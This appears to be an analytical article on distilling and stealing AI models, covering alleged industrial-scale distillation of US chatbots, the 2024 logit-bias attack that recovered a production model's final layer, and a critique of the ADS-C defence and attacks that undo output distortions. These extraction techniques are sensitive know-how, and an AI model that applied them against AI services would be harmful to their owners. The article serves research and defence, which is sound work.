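Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and alleges that the companies went through resellers who spread the traffic over many accounts. It attributed the campaigns to the companies using internet addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. It claims, for instance, that metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. The post does not include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check this evidence. Anthropic also competes with the companies it accused, and it used the accusations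 to argue for US export controls on chips, which it already supported.

According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation in February, telling a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and harvested its models' outputs. Google reported an attack with 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. In an April memo, the White House accused actors based mainly in China of such campaigns, as Axios reported in *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of the largest campaign against it so far. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment when Chen and Zhang (2026) reported the accusation for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*.

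The broadest accusation came on 8 September from the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the agencies allege that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens from American models, probably with the Chinese government's awareness, and that distillation is the core of these companies' development strategy. They also allege that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

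The agencies write in the advisory that DeepSeek distilled American models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and months after R1. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, though GPT-5 would still fall outside the period they give.

China's Ministry of Commerce replied the next day. According to the translation in *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (National Law Review, 2026), it called the accusations baseless and described distillation as a neutral method that companies use worldwide. It also accused the US of double standards, saying that American developers had disclosed extensive distillation of Chinese models.

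The companies said little in response to the advisory. Moonshot declined to comment, according to The Straits Times's *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.AI did not immediately answer the Associated Press, whose report appeared in Broadband Breakfast's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). Moonshot had told Chinese media that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not distillation, according to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026). In July, independent researchers had also pointed to a lack of evidence for the claims about Kimi K3, according to Shen's *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (2026).

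The best independent evidence came in November, when Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. It found that Chinese companies and universities had used American models to produce training data for domestic ones, including Alibaba's Qwen (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, The Straits Times). The findings make it hard to doubt that the practice is common in China, but they don't confirm the fraudulent accounts or the volumes that Anthropic and the agencies allege. Reuters also noted that distillation is not in itself illegal.

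### Learning from text instead of probabilities

To write a reply, a chatbot repeatedly computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, draws a token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. The customer normally sees only the finished text.

Suppose that after "The film was" a chatbot gives "good" a probability of 0.5, "long" 0.3 and "dull" 0.2. The soft label contains all three numbers. The reply contains only one of the words, which may be "long" even though the hard label is "good", the most likely word. If the provider always chose the most likely token, the text would be a series of hard labels.

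A student can still learn from such text. Its loss on a sampled token $x$ is $-\log q(x)$, where $q$ holds the student's probabilities. Averaged over everything the teacher might have drawn at that step, this is

$$\sum_x p(x)\,\big(-\log q(x)\big)=H(p,q),$$

the same cross-entropy that the student would minimise with the soft label at temperature 1. Sampled text therefore pulls the student towards the teacher's probabilities on average, but with much more noise. To estimate the 0.3 for "long" with a standard error of 0.03, a copier would need about 233 draws at that one position, because $0.3\times0.7/0.03^2\approx233$. A token with a probability of one in a million would appear once in a million draws on average. Nobody needs to repeat one prompt that often, since a student can combine what it learns from similar passages, but it needs more text to learn the same thing.

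Text also has advantages over a class label. A reply of 500 tokens gives the student 500 training targets, and it may contain the steps of a calculation or a working program. The copier can run the program and discard it if it fails, so the student trains only on the teacher's successes. Text works even when teacher and student split words into different tokens, whereas directly matching token probabilities requires a shared vocabulary. For these reasons, we can't use the large losses that hard labels caused in image students to estimate how much a chatbot's copier loses by seeing only text.

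The alleged campaigns still resemble the image attacks in that the copier supplies the inputs, here prompts, and the teacher supplies the answers. Anthropic alleges that the copiers used some prompts to have Claude write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, and others to have it grade answers against a list of criteria. In grading, the chatbot works as a classifier and the copier receives labels, much like the paid labelling service that Shafran and colleagues describe. Other prompts reportedly created tasks for reinforcement learning, in which a student tries something and receives a reward for success. This use is further from distillation in the 2015 sense, because the student doesn't have to imitate the teacher's answers.

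The detection methods differ from those for image classifiers. Atli and colleagues checked each query individually for images unlike the training data. But a chatbot accepts almost any text, and Anthropic says a single prompt from these campaigns may look harmless, so the company looks for tens of thousands of similar prompts across coordinated accounts.

Providers have also tried to make the text itself less useful to copiers. Many hide a model's full reasoning from customers. VOA reports that OpenAI disrupted an effort to extract such reasoning and linked part of that effort to people associated with Moonshot. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that in October Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which makes reasoning harder to extract by stopping users from altering a conversation's history. The three US agencies also recommend subtly altering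 the answers given to suspected copiers.

It is unknown how much the copied text improved any of the accused companies' models. Measuring that would require training the same model without the text, and no such comparison is public. Anthropic's figures, if correct, show how much the companies collected, but the companies also had their own data and methods.

### Token probabilities and the 2024 attack

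Some chatbot services return part of the distribution. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's API could return the log-probabilities of up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each step. OpenAI did not offer this while a model was reasoning, but GPT-5.2 supported it with reasoning switched off. Google's cloud service also offered log-probabilities for up to 20 tokens with some Gemini models, while Anthropic offered no token probabilities for Claude. A copier who has these log-probabilities can train on a truncated soft label instead of a single sampled token.

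Distilling a model with public weights doesn't require such an interface. The agencies' list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI published in 2025. Anyone who runs that model can read the probability it assigns to every token at every step.

In 2024 Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that token probabilities could reveal part of a model directly, without training a student. A language model's last layer computes its logits as

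$$z=Wh,$$

where $h$ is a list of $d$ internal values and the matrix $W$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. The vocabulary may have 100,000 tokens while $d$ is only a few thousand. Every list of logits is therefore a combination of the same $d$ columns. Somebody who collects more than $d$ such lists can count how many are independent, which reveals $d$, and can then recover $W$ up to an unknown linear transformation.

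OpenAI's interface returned only the five most likely tokens at the time, but it also let customers add a bias to the logits of chosen tokens. Adding the same large bias to tokens $i$ and $r$ brought both into the top five, and the bias cancelled in the difference:

$$\log p_i-\log p_r=(z_i+b)-(z_r+b)=z_i-z_r.$$

By repeating this for other tokens, an outsider could reconstruct all the logits, apart from a constant. Carlini and colleagues recovered the last layer of two older OpenAI models, ada ($d = 1{,}024$) and babbage ($d = 2{,}048$), for under \$20 in queries. They also found $d$ for GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that recovering its last layer would cost less than \$2,000.

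OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces after Carlini and colleagues informed them. OpenAI stopped letting the bias affect the log-probabilities it returned, so customers could no longer use it to bring a hidden token into the returned list. The change mainly made this kind of extraction more expensive, because Carlini and colleagues also described slower attacks that use only the bias and the resulting text. Ordinary distillation from the most likely tokens doesn't need the bias, so it still works wherever a service returns their probabilities.

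## Changing the served probabilities to spoil the student: ADS-C

Returning only the top class hides a classifier's probabilities from copiers, but also from honest customers. Researchers have therefore tried distorting the probabilities so that customers still get the right class, but a student trained on the full set of distorted probabilities does badly. Ullah and Khojasteh designed ADS-C (antidistillation sampling for classification) to stop an attacker who holds unlabelled in-distribution data. This attacker's queries look like any other customer's, so a detector of unusual queries can't pick them out.

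### Earlier distortions and how attackers undid them

*ModelGuard* (Tang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) compared several defences of this kind. The attacker queried classifiers of everyday objects and of birds with 50,000 ImageNet photographs, and knew each defence well enough to run it on any list of probabilities. The teachers were 85.67% accurate on objects and 82.19% on birds, and none of the defences in the table changed those figures. The table gives the accuracy of a student trained on the answers as served, then the accuracy of the best student from any attack.

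| What the teacher returns | Objects, answers as served | Objects, best attack | Birds, answers as served | Birds, best attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean probabilities | 83.00% | 83.00% | 71.28% | 71.28% |
| One decimal place | 79.53% | 81.76% | 63.27% | 66.33% |
| Top class only | 72.47% | 75.81% | 49.10% | 53.33% |
| Prediction poisoning | 66.20% | 82.80% | 49.90% | 71.16% |
| ModelGuard-W | 56.02% | 80.83% | 32.14% | 67.69% |
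| ModelGuard-S | 71.72% | 75.17% | 52.97% | 55.56% |

Rounding the probabilities takes almost no computation, but even rounding to one decimal place lowered the attacker's score by only 3.5 points on objects and 8.0 on birds. Returning only the top class lowered it by 10.5 and 22.2 points. The attacker recovered 3 to 4 of those points by sending several slightly altered versions of each photograph and averaging the answers.

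Prediction poisoning, which Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz proposed in 2019, mixes the clean probabilities $p$ with a misleading list $\eta$:

$$\hat p=(1-\alpha)\,p+\alpha\,\eta.$$

The owner chooses $\eta$ so that a student training on the mixture adjusts its parameters in a direction as different as possible from the correct one. Suppose the clean answer is 0.947 for cat, 0.047 for dog and 0.006 for truck, and $\eta$ puts everything on truck. With $\alpha=0.4$ the customer receives 0.57, 0.03 and 0.40. With $\alpha=0.5$ truck would overtake cat, so an owner who wants to keep the top class has to use a smaller $\alpha$. Kariyappa and Qureshi point out that finding $\eta$ takes several gradient calculations per query, which increases computation by orders of magnitude. They also found that the distorted answers remain correlated with the clean ones. *Efficient Model Stealing Defense with Noise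 Transition Matrix* (2024) reduces the computation by applying a trained noise matrix to the probabilities.

An attacker can exploit this correlation. The attack in *D-DAE* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2023) learns to undo fixed distortions. The attacker first identifies the owner's defence with a classifier trained to recognise the patterns that different defences leave in the answers. The attacker then trains some small models and applies the same defence to their outputs to get pairs of clean and distorted answers. A network trained on these pairs learns to turn distorted answers back into clean ones. In the tests by Tang and colleagues, the attack raised the object student's accuracy under prediction poisoning from 66.20% to 80.16%, and the bird student's from 49.90% to 60.94%.

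Tang and colleagues also built a stronger attack. It runs the defence on many candidate lists of probabilities, keeps the candidates whose distorted versions nearly match the answer received, and averages them. This attack produced the best-attack figures for rounding, poisoning and both versions of ModelGuard. Those figures are a worst case for the owner because Tang and colleagues drew the candidates from around the true clean answer, which a real attacker wouldn't have. A later defence, *QUEEN* (2024), includes both recovery attacks in its tests.

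The two versions of ModelGuard respond differently to the threat of recovery. ModelGuard-W searches for the most misleading probabilities that keep the same top class and stay within a limit on total change. On objects, a student trained on these probabilities did 16 points worse than one trained on the top class alone. Misleading probabilities can therefore be worse for a copier than no probabilities, but only if the copier trains on them as served. The averaging attack brought the student back to 80.83%.

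ModelGuard-S gives many photographs the same answer. For each top class, it keeps a list of answers it has already served. If an earlier answer is close enough to the new one, the customer gets the earlier answer. Otherwise, the customer gets the new answer, which is added to the list. Suppose the first cat photograph produced 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006, and the next produces 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The differences add up to 0.69, which is under the limit of 1 used in the tests, so the second customer also receives 0.947, 0.047 and 0.006. An attacker cannot tell from that answer which photograph produced it. The best student was about as accurate as when the teacher returned only the top class. Honest customers also receive distorted probabilities. In the example, the second customer receives a probability of 0.947 for cat when the teacher computed 0.6.

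### Teachers trained to resist distillation

An owner can also build the distortion into the classifier. *Undistillable* (2021) introduced the "nasty teacher", a network that learns to classify correctly while giving misleading probabilities to the wrong classes. If $a$ is the list of probabilities from an ordinary network for the same task, the nasty teacher's training minimises

$$H(y,p)-\omega\,D_{KL}(p\,\|\,a).$$

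The first term rewards giving the true class $y$ the highest probability. The second, weighted by $\omega$, rewards disagreeing with the ordinary network. Since the top class has to stay correct, most of the disagreement is in the non-target probabilities.

*Distilling the Undistillable* (Jandial, Khasbage and colleagues, 2022) presents two ways of training a student despite the defence, and reports that they improved learning from a nasty teacher by up to 68.63%. It also uses these findings to propose a stronger version of the defence.

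Other defences rely on attackers sending unusual inputs. *MISLEADER* (2025) does not, and protects the classifier with an ensemble of distilled models. Ullah and Khojasteh object that all such methods require retraining and access to the original training data, which may be impractical for a large classifier that is already deployed. ADS-C avoids retraining by changing only the probabilities that the teacher returns.

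### A penalty computed from a proxy student

ADS-C adapts antidistillation sampling, which Savani, Trockman and colleagues proposed for language models in 2025. The owner doesn't know what student the attacker will train, so they train a small student as a proxy. They then measure the average KL divergence between the proxy's probabilities and the teacher's on held-out images. This loss is $\ell$, the proxy's parameters are $\theta$, and the gradient of $\ell$ with respect to $\theta$ is $g$.

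Suppose the proxy now trains briefly on input $x$ with the label $y$. This moves its parameters a small distance $s$ in the direction that makes $y$ more probable, and the held-out loss changes by about

$$\ell\big(\theta+s\,\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(y|x)\big)-\ell(\theta)\;\approx\; s\;g\cdot\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(y|x).$$

If the result is positive, learning $y$ for this input makes the proxy worse on other images, which is what the owner wants. Calculating the gradient for every class and every query would be slow. But $g\cdot\nabla_\theta\log q_\theta(y|x)$ is also the rate at which $\log q_\theta(y|x)$ changes as the parameters move along $g$. The owner can therefore prepare two copies of the proxy, one moved slightly along $g$ and one moved slightly against it, and compare their answers:

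$$\Delta_y=\frac{\log q_{\theta+\varepsilon g}(y|x)-\log q_{\theta-\varepsilon g}(y|x)}{2\varepsilon}.$$

For example, if the two copies give "truck" log-probabilities of −3.9006 and −3.9234, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.003, then $\Delta$ for truck is $0.0228/0.006=3.8$. The owner adds this quantity, which Ullah and Khojasteh call the penalty, to the teacher's log-probabilities and rescales:

$$\hat p_y=\frac{p_y\,e^{\lambda\Delta_y}}{\sum_k p_k\,e^{\lambda\Delta_k}}.$$

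The strength $\lambda$ is the owner's choice. Each query costs two extra runs of a small network.

In its original form, this worked badly on classifiers. Ullah and Khojasteh had expected it to work better on a classifier than on a chatbot, because someone copying a classifier trains on the whole distorted list of probabilities instead of one sampled token. At strength 0.5 on CIFAR-100, the student lost 5.9 points of accuracy and the teacher lost 12.2. On CIFAR-10, the student lost 9.6 and the teacher 11.3. An owner could get as good a trade-off by deploying a less accurate classifier.

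### Confident teachers

The teachers' confidence explains this. The last column gives the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of the gap between each test image's two highest logits.

| Teacher | Accuracy | Median top probability | Median total for all other classes | Gap between top two logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 92.70% | above 0.99999 | 0.0000008 | 3.9 / 14.4 / 21.0 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 80.07% | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 1.1 / 8.3 / 17.0 |
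| CIFAR-100 | 71.23% | 0.994 | 0.006 | 0.7 / 5.5 / 15.0 |

The Tiny-ImageNet teacher has twice as many classes as the CIFAR-100 one but is more confident, probably because it started from ImageNet weights. Ullah and Khojasteh conclude that confidence depends on the model's quality and not on the number of classes. Three teachers are too few to establish that, though the more accurate teachers in the table are also the more confident ones.

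A weak penalty has little effect when a teacher is this confident. On CIFAR-10, each unit of strength typically raises the natural log of the ratio between the most favoured class's probability and the top class's by 16.3. At strength 0.2, that multiplies the ratio by about 26. Even if the favoured class began with all of the non-target probability, 8 × 10⁻⁷, it would end with only about 2 × 10⁻⁵, which would hardly affect a student.

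A stronger penalty has a noticeable effect, but it also changes the top class on images where the teacher was nearly undecided. On CIFAR-100, the gap between the two leading classes is below 1 for 13.4% of test images. The penalty is computed without using these gaps, and its size is almost unrelated to them. At strength 0.5, it changed the top class for 26.1% of CIFAR-100 test images and 14.8% of CIFAR-10 test images. Each change can make a correct teacher prediction wrong, but it teaches the student little because the two leading classes were already close.

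### Serving at a higher temperature

The owner could try to remedy this by softening the probabilities first, which gives the penalty more non-target probability to distort. Ullah and Khojasteh tested this by serving the teacher's probabilities at $T=4$, initially without a penalty. The attacker's student improved by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it lost 1.0 point at $T=4$ and 6.5 points at $T=12$.

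Ullah and Khojasteh attribute the difference to how much useful information the non-target probabilities hold. This fits the earlier evidence that students learn more from soft labels with a hundred classes than with ten. The amount of softening doesn't explain the difference, because CIFAR-10 served at $T=10$ has the same median confidence as CIFAR-100 at $T=4$, 0.42, yet the CIFAR-10 student got 5.2 points worse.

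They treat the served temperature as the owner's decision, but an attacker who receives probabilities with enough digits can soften undefended ones to $T=4$ without extra queries. An attacker can therefore get a stronger copy from an undefended service than the student trained on unsoftened CIFAR-100 probabilities.

Softening made the penalty far more damaging to the student. At strength 0.2, the penalty lowered a CIFAR-100 student's accuracy by 1.1 points without softening and by 17.8 with $T=4$. On CIFAR-10, the drop grew from 0.4 points to 27.7. But with softening, the teacher also lost 25.1 points on CIFAR-100 and 29.1 on CIFAR-10. Dividing the logits by 4 also divides the gaps between them by 4, so a penalty of 0.2 changes the same top classes as a penalty of 0.8 without softening.

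### The limit that keeps the top class fixed

ADS-C keeps the penalty and reduces its strength separately for each query. Let $t$ be the teacher's top class. For every other class $j$, define

$$\text{gap}_j=z_t-z_j,\qquad c_j=\Delta_j-\Delta_t.$$

The gap is how far $j$ trails the top class, and $c_j$ is how fast it catches up as the strength rises. Class $j$ draws level when the strength reaches $\text{gap}_j/c_j$. ADS-C stops slightly before any class does, leaving a small reserve $m$, which Ullah and Khojasteh set to 0.05:

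$$\lambda(x)=\min\left(\lambda,\;\min_{j:\,c_j>0}\frac{\text{gap}_j-m}{c_j}\right),$$

or zero if this is negative.

The proof that the top class never changes is short. The softmax preserves differences between log-probabilities, so after the penalty the top class leads class $j$ by

$$\log\hat p_t-\log\hat p_j=\text{gap}_j-\lambda(x)\,c_j.$$

If $c_j$ is zero or negative, the lead is at least $\text{gap}_j$. If $c_j$ is positive and the gap is at least $m$, then $\lambda(x)\,c_j$ is at most $\text{gap}_j-m$, which leaves a lead of at least $m$. If the gap is smaller than $m$, the strength is zero and the lead doesn't change. So the lead is at least the smaller of $m$ and $\text{gap}_j$, and both are positive as long as the teacher had a single top class. This holds for every input, including ones unlike anything in the training set.

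Suppose the teacher's logits for cat, dog and truck are 5, 2 and 0, and the penalties are −0.2, 0.8 and 3.8. Dog's logit starts 3 below cat's and gains 1 on it per unit of strength. Truck's starts 5 below but gains 4 per unit, so it would equal cat's first, at a strength of 1.25. If the owner requests a strength of 3, ADS-C calculates $(3-0.05)/1=2.95$ for dog and $(5-0.05)/4\approx1.24$ for truck, and uses 1.24.

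| Answer served | Cat | Dog | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 0.947 | 0.047 | 0.006 |
| Strength 1 | 0.665 | 0.090 | 0.245 |
| Strength 3 requested, ADS-C uses 1.24 | 0.471 | 0.081 | 0.448 |
| Strength 3 without the limit | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |

A customer who reads only the top class still gets "cat". A student trained on the third row learns that the image is nearly as likely to show a truck as a cat, and that it looks much more like a truck than a dog. In one of the paper's examples, the CIFAR-10 teacher assigns a 92% probability to "dog" for a photograph. A penalty of strength 0.5 would change the top class to "ship", so ADS-C reduces the strength to 0.49.

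### What the student loses

In the experiments, the attacker has all of the teacher's training images (50,000 for each CIFAR dataset and 100,000 for Tiny-ImageNet) but not their labels. The attacker sends each image to the teacher once and trains a small student network on the answers. The table gives the students' accuracies, averaged over three runs. The values in the $T=4$ row are the undefended results plus the reported changes.

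| Student trained on | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended probabilities | 47.34% | 81.44% | 47.84% |
| Undefended probabilities at $T=4$ | about 52.0% | about 80.4% | about 49.4% |
| Top class only | 47.01% | 81.55% | not reported |
| ADS-C at strength 1 | 37.16% | 64.74% | 45.19% |
| ADS-C at strength 3 | 29.95% | 51.80% | 34.51% |

At strength 3, ADS-C lowered the student's accuracy by 17.4 points on CIFAR-100, 29.6 on CIFAR-10 and 13.3 on Tiny-ImageNet, while the teacher's accuracy didn't change. Without the limit, doing the same damage would have lowered the teacher's accuracy by 27.5, 32.9 and 22.2 points. The student's agreement with the teacher also fell, from 49% to 31% on CIFAR-100 and from 83% to 52% on CIFAR-10.

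Even without the defence, the students were fairly weak copies. On CIFAR-100 the student was 24 points less accurate than its teacher, partly because it trained for only 50 passes without any cropping or flipping of the images. An attacker can train for longer and add cropping and flipping without sending another query, and Ullah and Khojasteh don't report how well the defence works against a better-trained student.

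### The attacker who keeps only the top class

ADS-C always preserves the teacher's top class, so an attacker who suspects distortion can discard the other probabilities and train on hard labels. In *D-ADD*, Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make this objection to all defences that preserve accuracy. The attacker doesn't need new queries, because the stored answers already contain the top class.

Ullah and Khojasteh ran this attack. The hard-label student reached 47.01% on CIFAR-100 and 81.55% on CIFAR-10, the same as it would have without the defence. The student trained on the defended probabilities scored 17.1 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 29.7 points lower on CIFAR-10. They conclude that the defence reverses the incentive to distil from served probabilities, since these train a student less well than the labels that come with them.

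That is true, but their results also show that the attacker loses little by switching to hard labels. Undefended probabilities beat hard labels by 0.33 points on CIFAR-100 and lost to them by 0.11 on CIFAR-10. Both differences are smaller than the typical variation between runs, which was 0.4 to 0.6 points. The 17.4- and 29.6-point losses therefore apply only to an attacker who trains on the distorted probabilities, and using hard labels instead reduces the loss to a third of a point at most. The paper's introduction describes soft labels as markedly more effective than hard ones, but its experiment found no such advantage at temperature 1, as Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge when they report the hard-label results.

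One would expect such a small difference when the attacker holds the whole training set, since the gain that Shafran and colleagues measured also disappeared as the attacker's share of the training data grew.

Softening changes the comparison on CIFAR-100, because an attacker who applies $T=4$ to undefended answers reaches about 52%, 5 points better than with hard labels. ADS-C may well remove that gain, although nobody has tested it against students trained on softened probabilities. Returning only the top class would certainly remove it.

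The defence could matter more to an attacker who depends on soft labels. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, students trained on surrogate photographs were 4 to 22 points more accurate with clean probabilities than with the top class alone. On CIFAR-100 the gap was 10.4 points, compared with a third of a point for Ullah and Khojasteh's attacker. Forcing an attacker who uses surrogate photographs back to hard labels would therefore be worthwhile, but Ullah and Khojasteh tested only an attacker who sends in-distribution queries, the kind that is hardest to detect.

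They also describe ADS-C as, to their knowledge, the first defence of its kind for classification with no loss of utility. They write, incorrectly, that no earlier distortion guarantees that the top class is preserved for every query. Both versions of ModelGuard require every answer to keep the top class, and Kariyappa and Qureshi describe an even earlier defence with the same requirement. The new part of ADS-C is a simple formula for how much of this particular penalty can be applied to each answer.

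### What customers lose

"No cost in utility" means that the top class is unchanged. Customers who use the probabilities are considerably worse off, and the limit lets us estimate by how much. At strength 3 without the limit, the penalty reduced the teacher's accuracy by 64.0 points on CIFAR-100 and 77.6 on CIFAR-10, so it must have changed the top class on at least that share of test images. On all of those images, ADS-C stops when the log-probability of the top class is at most 0.05 above that of the second most probable class. The top class is then at most $e^{0.05}$, or about 1.05, times as probable as the second, so its served probability can't exceed about 51%.

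With the defence, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 92.7% accuracy would report a confidence of 51% or less on more than three quarters of the test images. A customer who has a person check every answer below 90% confidence would have to check all of these. A bank that multiplies a probability of default by the size of a loan would get meaningless results. The undefended probabilities were also poorly calibrated, since the CIFAR-10 teacher's median confidence was above 99.999%. But a customer with some labelled examples can correct a classifier that is consistently too confident, whereas correcting one whose confidence depends on a hidden proxy is much harder.

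Ullah and Khojasteh acknowledge that the distortion harms applications such as risk estimation. At the strength they recommend, they report an average KL divergence of 0.8 to 0.9 between the clean and served probabilities on CIFAR-100. In the cat example, where the top probability fell from 0.947 to 0.471, the divergence is about 0.61. They argue that honest customers of a classification service read only the label. If so, the owner could return only the label, which protects at least as well against an informed attacker and misleads nobody. The remaining advantage of ADS-C is that it may fool attackers who haven't noticed the distortion, but many would notice that a good classifier rarely gives any class a probability above 0.51.

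The owner can harm a hard-label attacker as well only by giving some customers wrong answers. Ullah and Khojasteh lifted the limit on a random tenth of inputs at strength 3. On CIFAR-100 the teacher lost 6.4 points of accuracy, and the hard-label student fell from 47.0% to 38.5%. On CIFAR-10 the teacher lost 7.9 points and the student fell from 81.6% to 73.1%. The student lost only slightly more than the teacher, and when they lifted the limit on half of the inputs on CIFAR-100, the teacher lost more than the student.

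### Attacks on the penalty itself

Apart from the hard-label attack, all the results come from a student that trains on the served answers as they are. Ullah and Khojasteh considered an attacker who repeats queries to average out random noise, but ADS-C always gives the same answer to the same input, so repetition reveals nothing new. They didn't test attackers who average the answers to slightly altered versions of an image, or who train a network to recover the clean probabilities as Chen and colleagues did.

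They expect recovery to be difficult because the penalty depends on a proxy that the attacker can't see, and they leave a formal analysis to future work. The results in *ModelGuard* are a reason not to rely on that expectation. Students trained on ModelGuard-W's outputs were also much worse than students trained on hard labels, until Tang and colleagues tried an attack designed for that defense.

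The method and its code are public, so an attacker could start by training their own proxy. Each served log-probability is the clean one plus $\lambda(x)\Delta_j$, up to an additive constant. An attacker who knew the penalties $\Delta_j$ would therefore have only one unknown per query, the strength $\lambda(x)$. ModelGuard-S, by contrast, maps many clean answers to the same served answer, so even someone who knows the method can't tell which clean answer was the original.

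An attacker could use their own proxy to subtract the penalties only if separately trained proxies produce similar ones. In the experiments, the owner's proxy always had the same design as the attacker's student, which a real owner couldn't arrange. If penalties transfer well between networks, the defence should work against unfamiliar students, but the attacker's proxy should also reveal much of the distortion. If they transfer poorly, the attacker can't subtract them, and the owner has less reason to compute them so carefully. The damage might then come mostly from giving some wrong class almost half of the probability. Random penalties under the same limit would do that too, so training a student on them would show how much the proxy contributes.
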